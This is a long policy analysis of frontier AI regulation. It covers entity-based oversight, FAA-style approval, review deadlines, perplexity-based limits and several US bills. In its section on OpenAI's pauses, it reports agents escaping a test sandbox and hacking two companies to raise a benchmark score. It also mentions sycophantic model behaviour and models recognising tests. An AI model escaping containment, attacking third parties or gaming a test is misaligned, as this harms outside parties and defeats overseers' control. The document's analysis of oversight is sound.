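Most serious critics of model-by-model approval want some oversight, and many would direct it at the company. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues that "the model" is a poor thing to regulate. Developers update a model's weights almost every week to add features or fix faults. Researchers are also working on models that would keep learning while in use, so a regulator could never approve a final version. The company changes much less, and its regulator could examine how it does research, manages risk and protects its weights, as well as every model it builds, including those it uses only internally.

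Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan developed the idea in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They suggested that the law could cover companies based on a feature of the business, such as total spending on AI research and development. That spending does not depend on which training method is popular, so a new method would be less likely to take a leading developer outside the law than it might be to take a model below a computing threshold.

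Ball opposes giving oversight to a single government regulator. He argues that professions threatened by AI, such as law and medicine, would lobby it to restrict competing products. Government agencies are also slow to adopt new technology, and Congress may not fund them properly. His example is the Commerce Department bureau that enforces chip export controls. It has bipartisan support but too little money and outdated computer systems.

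Ball proposes private certification instead. The government would authorise several private bodies to set standards and check that developers meet them. Joining would be voluntary. Developers that joined would have to meet a higher standard of care, and in return the law would protect them from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused their models. Ball expects competition between the bodies on cost and technical methods to keep them up to date.

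Private certifiers might also compete on leniency, since a developer that can choose its certifier has a reason to pick a lenient one. Ball acknowledges this danger and includes safeguards against it. He also concedes that any AI regulator, public or private, will struggle to hire experts and keep up with the technology, and that the British and American government AI institutes have by most accounts hired well. His case that private bodies would be faster therefore rests largely on how companies and agencies have behaved in other fields. He does not oppose testing before release, and his list of useful safeguards includes giving the government early access to models so that it can test them for national security risks.

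### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would write much of this into law, with compulsory requirements. Ripon Advance quotes the bill's Republican sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, as saying that regulation must keep pace with AI without undermining American innovation. The July 2026 version divides developers into three tiers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

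| Tier | Which developers it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Those that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a transparency report by the time of release, and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and pay for a yearly outside audit of compliance |
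| Very large | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed outside organisation to assess continuously whether the company is controlling catastrophic risk well enough |

The main innovation is in the top tier, where a licensed independent verification organisation would judge whether a company's plan and safeguards are good enough. An ordinary audit checks only whether the company is following its own plan. The verification organisation could also see unredacted records at any time. Fathom (2026), which promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill as the most complete federal framework of its kind. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote his proposal.

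The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has provisions aimed directly at the pacing problem. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to write the main rules and would review the requirements for developers' plans at least once a year. To get a licence, a verifier would have to explain how it would keep its methods up to date, and it could lose the licence if those methods became obsolete.

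The computing threshold looks less adaptable. It counts post-training as well as the first training run, which partly fixes the problem with reasoning models, but the Under Secretary could only raise it, not lower it. Ball estimates that AI algorithms were becoming about 400 per cent more efficient each year. Even at a fourfold gain a year, a developer could match a model that once took 10²⁶ operations with about 6 × 10²⁴ two years later, well under the threshold. The largest companies would still qualify because they keep training bigger models, but a newcomer with an equally dangerous model might not.

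A deeper difficulty is that the verifiers would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, based on the probability and size of both. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can assign those probabilities. Moving the judgement from a regulator to a private verifier would not provide the evidence needed to assign them.

Other critics thought the July bill too weak. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the bill assigns many duties with 180-day deadlines to an office it creates in a single line of its definitions. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. This gap matters because employees are often the first to know when a company ignores its own safety plan.

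On 19 November 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who had led the original bill with Obernolte, released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that the updated version still relies on independent verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards but, unlike the July version, would not override stronger state laws. Obernolte had not formally joined the updated bill by 4 December, and neither version had become law.

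### When a well-run developer releases a dangerous model

Good procedures make a dangerous release less likely but cannot rule one out. OpenAI had a published safety policy and an established testing process when it released a GPT-4o update that flattered users in April 2025. Its own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that the company released the update after formal tests and early user trials looked good, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. An auditor who examined OpenAI's procedures that spring could have rated them highly without learning that this update was faulty.

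The same case supports the critics of approval. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases was specifically for flattery, and a government reviewer working from a standard list would probably not have tested for it either. To catch the problem, a reviewer would have needed to spend time with the model and take the testers' unease seriously.

Frequent releases make the problem worse. Suppose a careful developer's procedures fail on one release in a hundred. If the industry makes 15 releases a year, roughly the rate implied by one flagship every 24 days, the chance of at least one failure in a year is about 14 per cent. The failure rate is illustrative, but the example shows how an organisation can be reliable on each release while the industry still has a serious failure every few years.

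The FRONTIER Act's sponsors evidently saw the problem, because the July version includes a power to suspend individual models. A verifier that decided a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one. The Secretary could renew the suspension only after a new finding, and would have to justify the order if the developer challenged it.

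A type certificate puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. An emergency order works only if somebody recognises the danger in time, and it comes too late for model weights that people have already downloaded. EASA approves both the manufacturer's design organisation and each new airliner design.

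## The case that approval can be made fast enough

Supporters of pre-market approval agree that nobody could wait years for each frontier model, so they propose starting the review earlier. If a regulator follows a model from the planning stage and decides on the tests while the model is still training, only the testing remains once the model is finished. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) works this idea out in detail, using the FAA's type certification process as a template.

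### Salvador's scheme, gate by gate

Salvador imagines a Federal AI Administration that would follow each project through five phases. At the end of each of the first four, the developer would need the agency's approval to continue.

In the first phase, while the developer is still choosing a design, it talks informally with the agency about which features will be hard to prove safe, and the two can start work on new tests for them. The phase ends when the developer reports how much computation it plans to use for training. A project above 10²⁶ operations enters the full process. Most smaller projects leave the process at this point, though the agency could require one with an unusual design to continue.

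Next, the developer applies for permission to train. It describes the model's architecture, its training data and how it will offer the model to users, gives a timetable for the training run, and shows that its data centres are secure. Most unusually, it must also predict, with a margin of error, how well the model will perform at each checkpoint, an intermediate version saved during training. A board of officials and outside experts checks the reasoning behind these forecasts before the agency issues a Training Authorization. Boeing needs permission to fly a prototype, but not to build one. Salvador requires permission before training because a thief could steal a model's weights as soon as training has produced them.

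During the several months of training, the agency's inspectors compare the checkpoint results with the forecasts. If the model does much better than predicted, the developer must revise its forecasts and may have to tighten security. If a model matched the best in the world a third of the way through training and was still improving, the board could order a pause. Meanwhile, the agency writes the certification basis, and the developer writes a plan of experiments to meet each item on it. If the checkpoint results suggest, for example, that the model will be able to browse the internet unaided, the agency can add a special condition that it must obey the files that websites use to restrict automated visitors. The third gate is the agency's acceptance of both documents and the final model.

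The developer runs the full set of tests only after that. It hands over each result as it comes in, so the agency can start checking at once. The agency has complete access to the model, repeats a sample of the experiments and may add tests the developer has never seen. If the model fails a requirement, the developer can retrain it and repeat a large share of the tests, or accept a narrower release. Once the agency is satisfied, it issues a card stating the conditions under which the developer may deploy the model.

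In the fifth phase, after release, the developer reports incidents and the agency inspects the developer's sites. The approval does not expire, but the two retest the model together as users find new ways to get more out of it.

Most of the time saving comes from the third phase. The developer would spend those months training the model anyway, so planning the tests in parallel adds nothing to the schedule if the planning finishes when the training does. Salvador expects the planning to finish somewhat later, because the last checkpoints affect the plan.

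He sorts the obstacles to his scheme into shallow, blurry and deep ones, and counts regulatory delay among the deep ones. He writes that no developer's lead lasts more than a year, so the tolerable delay may be quite small, and it may be hard to keep delays that short without making the scrutiny less reliable. His other deep challenges are writing a complete list of requirements, proving that a model meets them and choosing a computing threshold that stays sensible.

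### What faster releases do to the scheme

Salvador assumed that each developer would release a new model generation every one to two years, and that the agency would receive no more than a few new projects a year. By a generation he meant a step like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and one to two years may still be about right for new base models. But customers use every release, and by early 2026 OpenAI was replacing its flagship every 81 days on average and Anthropic every 65.

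At that pace the phases of successive models overlap. A developer that takes a year to get from a first plan to a release, and releases a flagship every 73 days, would have five models in the process at any time. The agency might be reviewing forecasts for one, monitoring another's training and repeating experiments on a third. With five such developers, the agency would have 25 open projects.

Post-training causes a harder problem. When Salvador wrote, the first training run used most of the computing power, so it made sense to require the main approval before that run. Developers now rely much more on repeated post-training. If each round counted as a new project, it would need its own forecasts and authorisation, and the paperwork might take longer than the training. If each round counted as a change to an approved model, the new version might reach customers before anyone had examined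 it properly. Salvador would let developers fine-tune a released model to fix a safety problem while it stays in service, as long as they notify the agency. The agency may then want some tests repeated. That is reasonable for a repair but risky for an update that makes the model much more capable.

Short intervals also help the regulator in some ways. Once the regulator has approved a data centre, a developer can train several models there. Tests and staff knowledge carry over from one model to the next, at least in part. A developer that needs another approval in ten weeks also has a stronger reason to be honest than one that will not need another for ten years. Salvador suggests that the longer gap between approvals may be why Boeing was more willing to risk evading the rules on the 737 MAX than an AI developer would be.

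### How many reviews would run at once

The regulator's average caseload is the number of releases a year times the review time in years, the same formula used for aircraft projects under way. Together, the three leading developers released flagship models at a rate of about 15 a year. A law that also covered their cheaper and more specialised models, and other developers' models, might apply to about three times as many releases, say 46 a year.

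| Review time | Reviews under way at 15 releases a year | Reviews under way at 46 releases a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1 | 4 |
| 90 days | 4 | 11 |
| 5 years | 75 | 230 |

An agency could plausibly manage 11 reviews at once, but with 230 it would make little progress, and most of the models would be obsolete before it finished.

A shorter review does not necessarily require a larger agency. If examining a model took 900 person-days and the work divided neatly, ten people could do it in 90 days and thirty could do it in 30. Either way, ignoring weekends and holidays, the agency would need about 113 reviewers to handle 46 releases in a year. According to Salvador, the FAA's Aircraft Certification Service employs more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other experts. But some of the work, such as interpreting an ambiguous result, would not go three times as fast with thirty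 people as with ten.

Releases also bunch together, which pushes the agency's workload further above its average when reviews are short. If the developers had submitted the ten flagships of August 2025 to March 2026 for a 30-day review on the days they released them, the agency would have had between one and two reviews under way on average. But on 11 December 2025 it would have had four, and for almost four weeks from 10 January it would have had none. With a 90-day review, the average would have been just under four and the peak five. An agency that promises quick decisions therefore needs a lot of spare capacity, or reviewers it can borrow.

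### Why a review could be quick

Testing software is usually faster than testing aircraft. Boeing had only a few 787s to test, so its test flying took 20 months. A developer can run thousands of copies of a model at the same time, and an automated test of ten thousand questions may take only a few hours. If the developer changes the model, it can easily repeat the test. Salvador says most experiments on a model, once built, take much less time than a flight test.

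Building the tests is often the slow part. A regulator that wants to know whether a model could help a beginner grow a dangerous virus has to find experts, write realistic tasks and work out what a competent beginner could do without the model. If it uses human volunteers in a laboratory, buying more computers won't speed up the work. Salvador notes that models master most of the field's standard tests within a few years, after which those tests no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. The regulator would therefore have to keep designing new tests in advance, and the quiet weeks between bursts of releases are a good time to do it.

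The small number of developers also helps. The FDA oversees about 30,000 medical products and nearly 40,000 sites that make them, whereas Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, counts roughly five frontier AI companies. A few officials could know each company well. Khan also points out that testing a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. She thinks a regulator would spend its budget mainly on experts, whom the companies also want to hire, and on secure computers for classified work.

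But the number of developers may not stay small if the law relies on a fixed computing threshold. Salvador cites an estimate that the cost of training a model as capable as one at the 10²⁶ threshold would fall from more than $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028. The regulator would then have to choose between handling far more applicants and raising the threshold, which would let some dangerous models through. Even a few companies can produce many models, especially if the law also covers versions they use only internally.

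Staff may be harder to find than money. Salvador reports that about 5 per cent of people with AI doctorates worked in government, compared with 9 per cent of all doctorate holders. He suggests bringing in academics for particular projects and letting trusted developers run more of the tests themselves, much as the FAA delegates findings to manufacturers' staff. Letting developers run more tests would shorten the queue but reduce some of the independence people want from a regulator.

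The best evidence that approval gets faster with practice comes from medicines. Salvador cites an analysis by Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, which found that the FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, even though the agency was approving many more drugs. He expects similar gains in AI, mainly from accumulated tests and guidance. For drugs, money surely mattered too. Since 1992, manufacturers have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency has committed to target dates. By 2024, fees supplied $2.4 billion of the $4.6 billion it spent on the safety of medical products.

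However, the FDA took 42 years to get its reviews down to 11 months, which is still about four times OpenAI's average interval between flagships. The 11 months also exclude clinical trials, which can take up to a decade and are mostly over before the review begins. The drug record is good evidence that a well-funded regulator can cut its own delays by two-thirds, but weak evidence that one can decide in weeks.

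### What happens when the deadline passes

A law can speed up approval by giving the regulator a deadline, but it must then also specify whether the product can go on sale if the regulator misses that deadline.

Under a 1938 American law, a manufacturer could begin selling a new drug if the FDA had not objected within 60 days, although the agency could extend the period. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer in charge, thought the safety evidence was poor. She repeatedly told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. The drug was still unapproved in November 1961, when doctors in Germany linked it to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress gave the FDA 180 days to review a new drug and barred companies from selling it until the agency approved it, even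 if the deadline had passed.

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a default closer to that of 1938. Its plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release, once it had the staff and equipment. If CAISI did not finish within a time limit set by law, for any reason, including a lack of people or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. CAISI could not block a release even if it finished on time. It would recommend safeguards, and the developer would publish the findings, explain its response and make its own decision.

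Khan objects that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, because an overloaded evaluator would lead to automatic release. She accepts that the plan avoids making one government office the censor of new technology. She thinks publicity and the threat of liability might be enough for most risks, but would do much less about the worst ones, since a lawsuit cannot undo a catastrophe. She proposes either matching CAISI's funding to its workload or replacing automatic release with a time-limited extension.

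The incentives support her objection. If a model can be released whenever the evaluator misses the deadline, a developer gains when the evaluator is short of staff and has little reason to answer questions quickly near the deadline. Even without anyone planning it, three companies releasing flagship models within two weeks, as happened in November 2025, could overwhelm a small office. Pausing the deadline while the developer owed information would remove the incentive to delay answers, but it wouldn't prevent an overload when several models arrive at once.

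If silence means refusal, the regulator will be tempted to delay, because the public will blame it for approving a dangerous model, while few people will notice the benefits lost through a late approval. It could hold up a model indefinitely without explaining why. Khan's extension limits that danger, but when the extension runs out, the law must still treat silence as either approval or refusal. A sensible version might allow only one extension, require the regulator to give written reasons for it, and keep the model off the market afterwards only if the tests had already found a serious problem.

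Deadlines can also lower the quality of decisions. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drugs the FDA had approved in the last two months before its target date were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed some of their data, and the researchers issued a correction but kept their main conclusion. If they are right, a deadline can lead reviewers to approve too hastily even when missing it does not mean automatic approval. AI reviewers with a few weeks would be under far more pressure than drug reviewers with ten months.

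Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, does not share its preference. Khan reports that eight days later Anthropic published a plan for FAA-style testing, under which the government could block a model that failed or order its withdrawal.

### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, on 3 December 2026, according to his news release (republished by Targeted News Service). The bill's regulator would rely on independent verification organisations to test the models, Hashim and colleagues report, whereas the SAFE AI Act would use government evaluators.

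Using outside organisations as verifiers could speed up approval, because they can pay market salaries and several can work at once during a busy month. A developer would still have to wait for the verifier to finish its tests and then for the regulator to read the results and decide. If officials don't trust a verifier's work, they may repeat it.

Salvador and Khan both doubt that AI needs private assessors. Salvador argues that a few projects a year could not support a competitive market of them, and that a model's details are too valuable to hand to small firms. Khan thinks that with about five developers to assess, government staff might get started sooner and stay more independent. Faster releases weaken Salvador's argument about volume, because 46 reviews a year could keep several assessors in business, but they don't address the concern about developers' secrets.

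Under an approval requirement, a developer normally cannot release a model until the regulator grants permission. The bill's effect on release dates will therefore depend heavily on how long the verifiers and the regulator are allowed to take. With a written procedure, developers would at least know what to expect. The Center for American Progress describes the Trump administration's handling of frontier models in 2026 as a de facto licensing regime, although the June executive order had disclaimed any mandatory licence. After the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models, members of Congress from both parties had to write to ask how the review worked and what would restore access, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo.

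### China's filing system

China has required something close to approval since 15 August 2023. Before a company can offer the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion, which in practice includes almost any chatbot, it must complete a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The filing is formally a registration, but officials can refuse it, and the company has to wait for them to accept it.

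The company does much of the testing itself, following a technical document that a national standards committee published in early 2024. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including subversion, discrimination and breach of copyright. Testers sample 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions on a forbidden list and no more than 5 per cent of those on a harmless list. The company sends its results to the provincial office of the regulator, which can test the model itself before passing the file to Beijing.

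The first approvals came very quickly. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the public on 31 August 2023, sixteen days after the rules took effect. But Baidu had unveiled it 168 days earlier, and regulators had been working on the rules for much of that time. Later applicants have generally waited months. An employee of one AI company told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that the company had failed at its first attempt without a clear explanation, and had to ask other companies what to change before it passed.

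Even so, the regulator had accepted an impressive 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. If each took four months, officials had about 80 applications in progress at any time, many more than an American regulator would have with 46 releases a year. Companies that build a product on someone else's accepted model can use a simpler local registration, which reduces the work for officials in Beijing.

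Compulsory review has not stopped Chinese developers from releasing strong models often. But the review mainly concerns what a chatbot says, especially about politics, and officials can judge that by reading its answers. It does not cover models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad. A regulator can also tolerate a chatbot that gives unacceptable answers to one question in ten, as the 90 per cent pass mark allows, but not a model that gives useful help with one in ten requests for a biological weapon.

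## The case that releases should wait for the testing

Salvador's scheme and OpenAI's June plan both try to fit a review into the time that developers leave between models. Another group argues that the time needed for testing should determine that interval. A company decides when to release a model, and nothing in the technology obliges it to replace its flagship every 81 days. On this view, if adequate testing takes six months, new models should come at least six months apart.

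Some of the people who want a slower pace build the models themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring (making models behave as intended, and noticing when they don't) well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He wanted voluntary safety commitments to become mandatory standards, according to Mink, in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". It did not call for an immediate slowdown, but asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, Fortune (2026) reports.

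### Late certificates and late aircraft

In aviation, late certification delays an aircraft's entry into service. The FAA held back the official flight tests of Boeing's 777X for three years, while Airbus was free to sell its competing A350. Boeing waited because airlines could not legally carry passengers in an uncertified 777X. A company can evidently survive a long wait while its rival keeps selling, if the law gives it no alternative.

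The comparison is weaker on competition. Two manufacturers make most large airliners and have orders booked years ahead, and an airline that has planned its routes and trained its pilots around one aircraft cannot easily switch. But a business that buys access to an AI model can often change supplier by editing a few lines of code, and a flagship model released six months late may already be behind its rivals.

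Aviation also has an accepted safety standard. Boeing and the FAA had agreed on the 777X's certification basis, even if they could disagree about whether the aircraft met it. An AI developer required to wait for "adequate" testing would first want to know what counts as adequate.

### Altman and Brockman's evolving limits

Altman and Brockman gave a partial answer on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability limits, which could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew.

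In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) writes that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But the essay doesn't say where that limit should be, who would check that developers complied, or what would happen to a developer that didn't. Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That complaint is fair, since the limit has no number. Still, the proposal would change the default, because a developer that reached the threshold would have to stop unless it could justify going on.

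### Perplexity as a measure

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed eight days earlier. A language model reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every possible next one. Perplexity summarises how good those predictions are. A model that typically gives the correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. At a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, so lower is better. Researchers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss:

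*Loss = average of −ln(probability given to the correct token)*

*Perplexity = e^loss*

Prediction draws on many other skills. For instance, working out what a computer program is supposed to do helps in predicting its next line. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most other techniques in modern AI use the intelligence that comes from training on prediction.

Since GPT-3.5, OpenAI has measured its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of their training data, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The losses below are Pachocki's, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last two columns convert them, assuming natural logarithms.

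| Model or range | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | About 50% |

Perplexity would give a regulator a warning sign without requiring it to guess which dangerous skill to test for. It would also reflect gains in training efficiency, which thresholds based on computing power miss. For that reason, an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thinks perplexity is a better guide than computing power alone, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

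The score does not show which abilities a model will have. Pachocki himself says he doesn't know which ones will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, so a limit there would be a precaution rather than a response to a known danger.

He also wants to combine perplexity with other measurements. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the main passage, in which Pachocki proposes limits that developers would not cross until they reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He expects the main current methods of checking alignment to work less well in that range, partly because models will get better at recognising when they are being tested.

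### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it misses much of what makes models capable, it is easy to game, and a limit on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for successful answers.

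Loss misses so much because it describes only the base model. GPT-4o and o1, two OpenAI models from 2024, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to The Rupture Brief. The difference came from post-training, in which o1 learned to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's own graph suggests that this was not an isolated case. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although they are almost three years apart. If a limit had been set slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI might have been able to release GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 without reaching it.

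Companies could easily game the limit, partly because each tests its models on its own private code. A developer close to the limit could pick code that is harder to predict. Even without gaming, scores are hard to compare because companies split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token.

Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well overall, but one company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250. The first measures an average loss of 0.80 per token, and the second measures 0.64. Under a common limit of 0.68, the second company would have to stop while the first could continue. A careless version of OpenAI's proposal could therefore stop Anthropic first, even if its model were no better.

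An outside body could fix most of the comparison problem by testing every model on the same secret text and dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. The incentive would be harder to fix, because if a rule capped only the loss, developers would put more of their computing power into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns may be a more dangerous path. The rule would also need a measure for finished models, probably a regularly updated set of capability tests.

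The bigger gap is in measuring safety. Altman and Brockman's proposal needs one measure of a model's capability and another of whether its safeguards are sufficient, and the argument between OpenAI and Anthropic has mostly been about the first. Supporters of waiting can reasonably argue that the lack of an agreed safety test is a poor reason to release a model, but a rule must also specify when the wait ends. Without an agreed test, a developer that judged its own safeguards could approve them whenever it liked, and a strict regulator could delay a model indefinitely.

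### The SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act would give the government a role in these decisions. Two Democrats, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Representative Celeste Maloy, released an outline of it on 19 November 2026. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations (Office of Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Its emergency power to stop a model would apply only when the danger was serious and immediate. Maloy said companies should be able to show they had done their homework before their systems went into wide use.

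Hashim and colleagues report that the bill would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. This power differs from approving models one at a time, because a regulator might find each of five successive models acceptable and still conclude that they had come too quickly for safety research to keep up. To use this power, the government would need a measure of growth, and Kaplan's objections would apply if it chose perplexity.

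The limits might also come too late. If Congress had passed the bill in December 2026, the measures with an 18-month delay would have started in mid-2028. But Pachocki thinks a new burst of advances in pretraining (the first large training run) is conceivable as early as 2027.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its most important work twice in 2026. The first pause had two causes. On 21 July, the company revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy.

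OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It used the time to isolate its research systems more securely and to monitor more of its training. On 18 August, when it announced the pause, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The extra monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

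The second pause covered more of the work but was slightly shorter. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Since then it has trained frontier models without a live internet connection. In their November essay, Altman and Brockman said this pause had put OpenAI at a real disadvantage to its competitors.

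The pauses show that a leading developer can halt valuable work at short notice and use the time to fix specific faults. They are much weaker evidence that developers could wait as long as the testing takes. The pauses lasted about 25 days in total, less than a third of OpenAI's average interval between flagship releases. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume. It released Astra in early September, less than a month after finding that the model might be critically dangerous.

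Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, did not pause in August. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause. Whether or not they did, OpenAI did not have to keep its models on hold for months while customers left for a better one.

### Rivals who do not wait

Developers' policies show how hard it would be to make releases wait for testing. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, Fortune (2025) reported. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but rolled back that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

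This is the prisoner's dilemma in the title of Axios's July article. Every company might prefer that all of them wait, but each does better by going ahead, whether or not the others wait. A promise to wait does little to change that if it lapses when a rival goes ahead.

A law that applied to every developer would help a lot, because an equal delay would not change the order of their releases. The United States could also make foreign companies meet the same conditions before selling their models to Americans, just as Airbus needs the FAA's approval to sell its airliners to American carriers. But it could not easily stop a foreign developer from training a stronger model for use at home, or from publishing the weights. To address this, Anthropic called in June 2026 for a globally coordinated way to pause. Until one exists, how long American developers can wait without falling behind depends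 on their lead over developers who won't wait.

That lead may not last. OpenAI expects models from around the world, including open ones that anyone can download, to move closer to the current frontier. Brockman has described a limited period in which frontier AI can help people defend their computer systems. If a company holds back a model that is good at finding security flaws, defenders may have less time to use it before attackers get something similar.

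### Benefits postponed

Waiting would also delay any benefits of a new model, such as those in medicine and science. Under a fixed 90-day review, for example, customers would get each improvement 90 days later, though they would still have the previous model in the meantime.

Widening the gap between models could have a bigger drawback, because the lag would grow with each release. If OpenAI doubled its 81-day interval and each model still improved on the last by the same amount, the public would wait two years for a model it could otherwise have had in one.

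The lag would be smaller if the company kept developing at full speed and delayed only the releases, because each released model would improve more on the last. But testers would examine a less familiar model each time, and employees would be working with systems far more capable than any the public had seen. Pachocki's proposed limits avoid this by restricting development itself.

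## The compromise of full approval for new designs and shorter approval for derivatives

A regulator could avoid both long waits and rushed decisions by examining a few AI models in full and giving later versions a shorter review. Aviation regulators have worked this way for decades. When Boeing changes an aircraft that the FAA has already certified, the agency concentrates on the changes and relies on earlier evidence for the rest. To do the same for AI, someone would have to decide which releases are new designs and which are changed versions of old ones.

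### When a changed aircraft needs a new certificate

US rules in eCFR's *Subpart D—Changes to Type Certificates* divide design changes into minor and major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on the aircraft's weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that affects whether it is fit to fly. The FAA can let a manufacturer approve minor changes by an agreed method before submitting any data. For a major change, the manufacturer must submit its data and show that the change and every area it affects meet the rules.

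The most extensive changes need a new type certificate. eCFR's *§ 21.19 Changes requiring a new type certificate* requires one when the FAA would have to carry out "a substantially complete investigation" of the aircraft. The FAA's guidance, *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016), explains that such an investigation is needed when most of the existing evidence no longer applies. The manufacturer then cannot argue that the new version is safe because it resembles the old one. Regulators in Brazil, Canada and Europe adopted the same list of examples as the FAA, and Britain's rule, the CAA's *21.A.19 Changes requiring a new type-certificate*, has almost the same wording as the American one.

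Few design changes are big enough to require a new type certificate. The FAA issued the 737's certificate in 1967 and had amended it 13 times by 2020, according to the Special Committee (2020), a panel the US Transportation Secretary appointed after the two 737 MAX crashes. Boeing put new engines on each of the three later generations without needing a new certificate.

### Which standards a changed aircraft must meet

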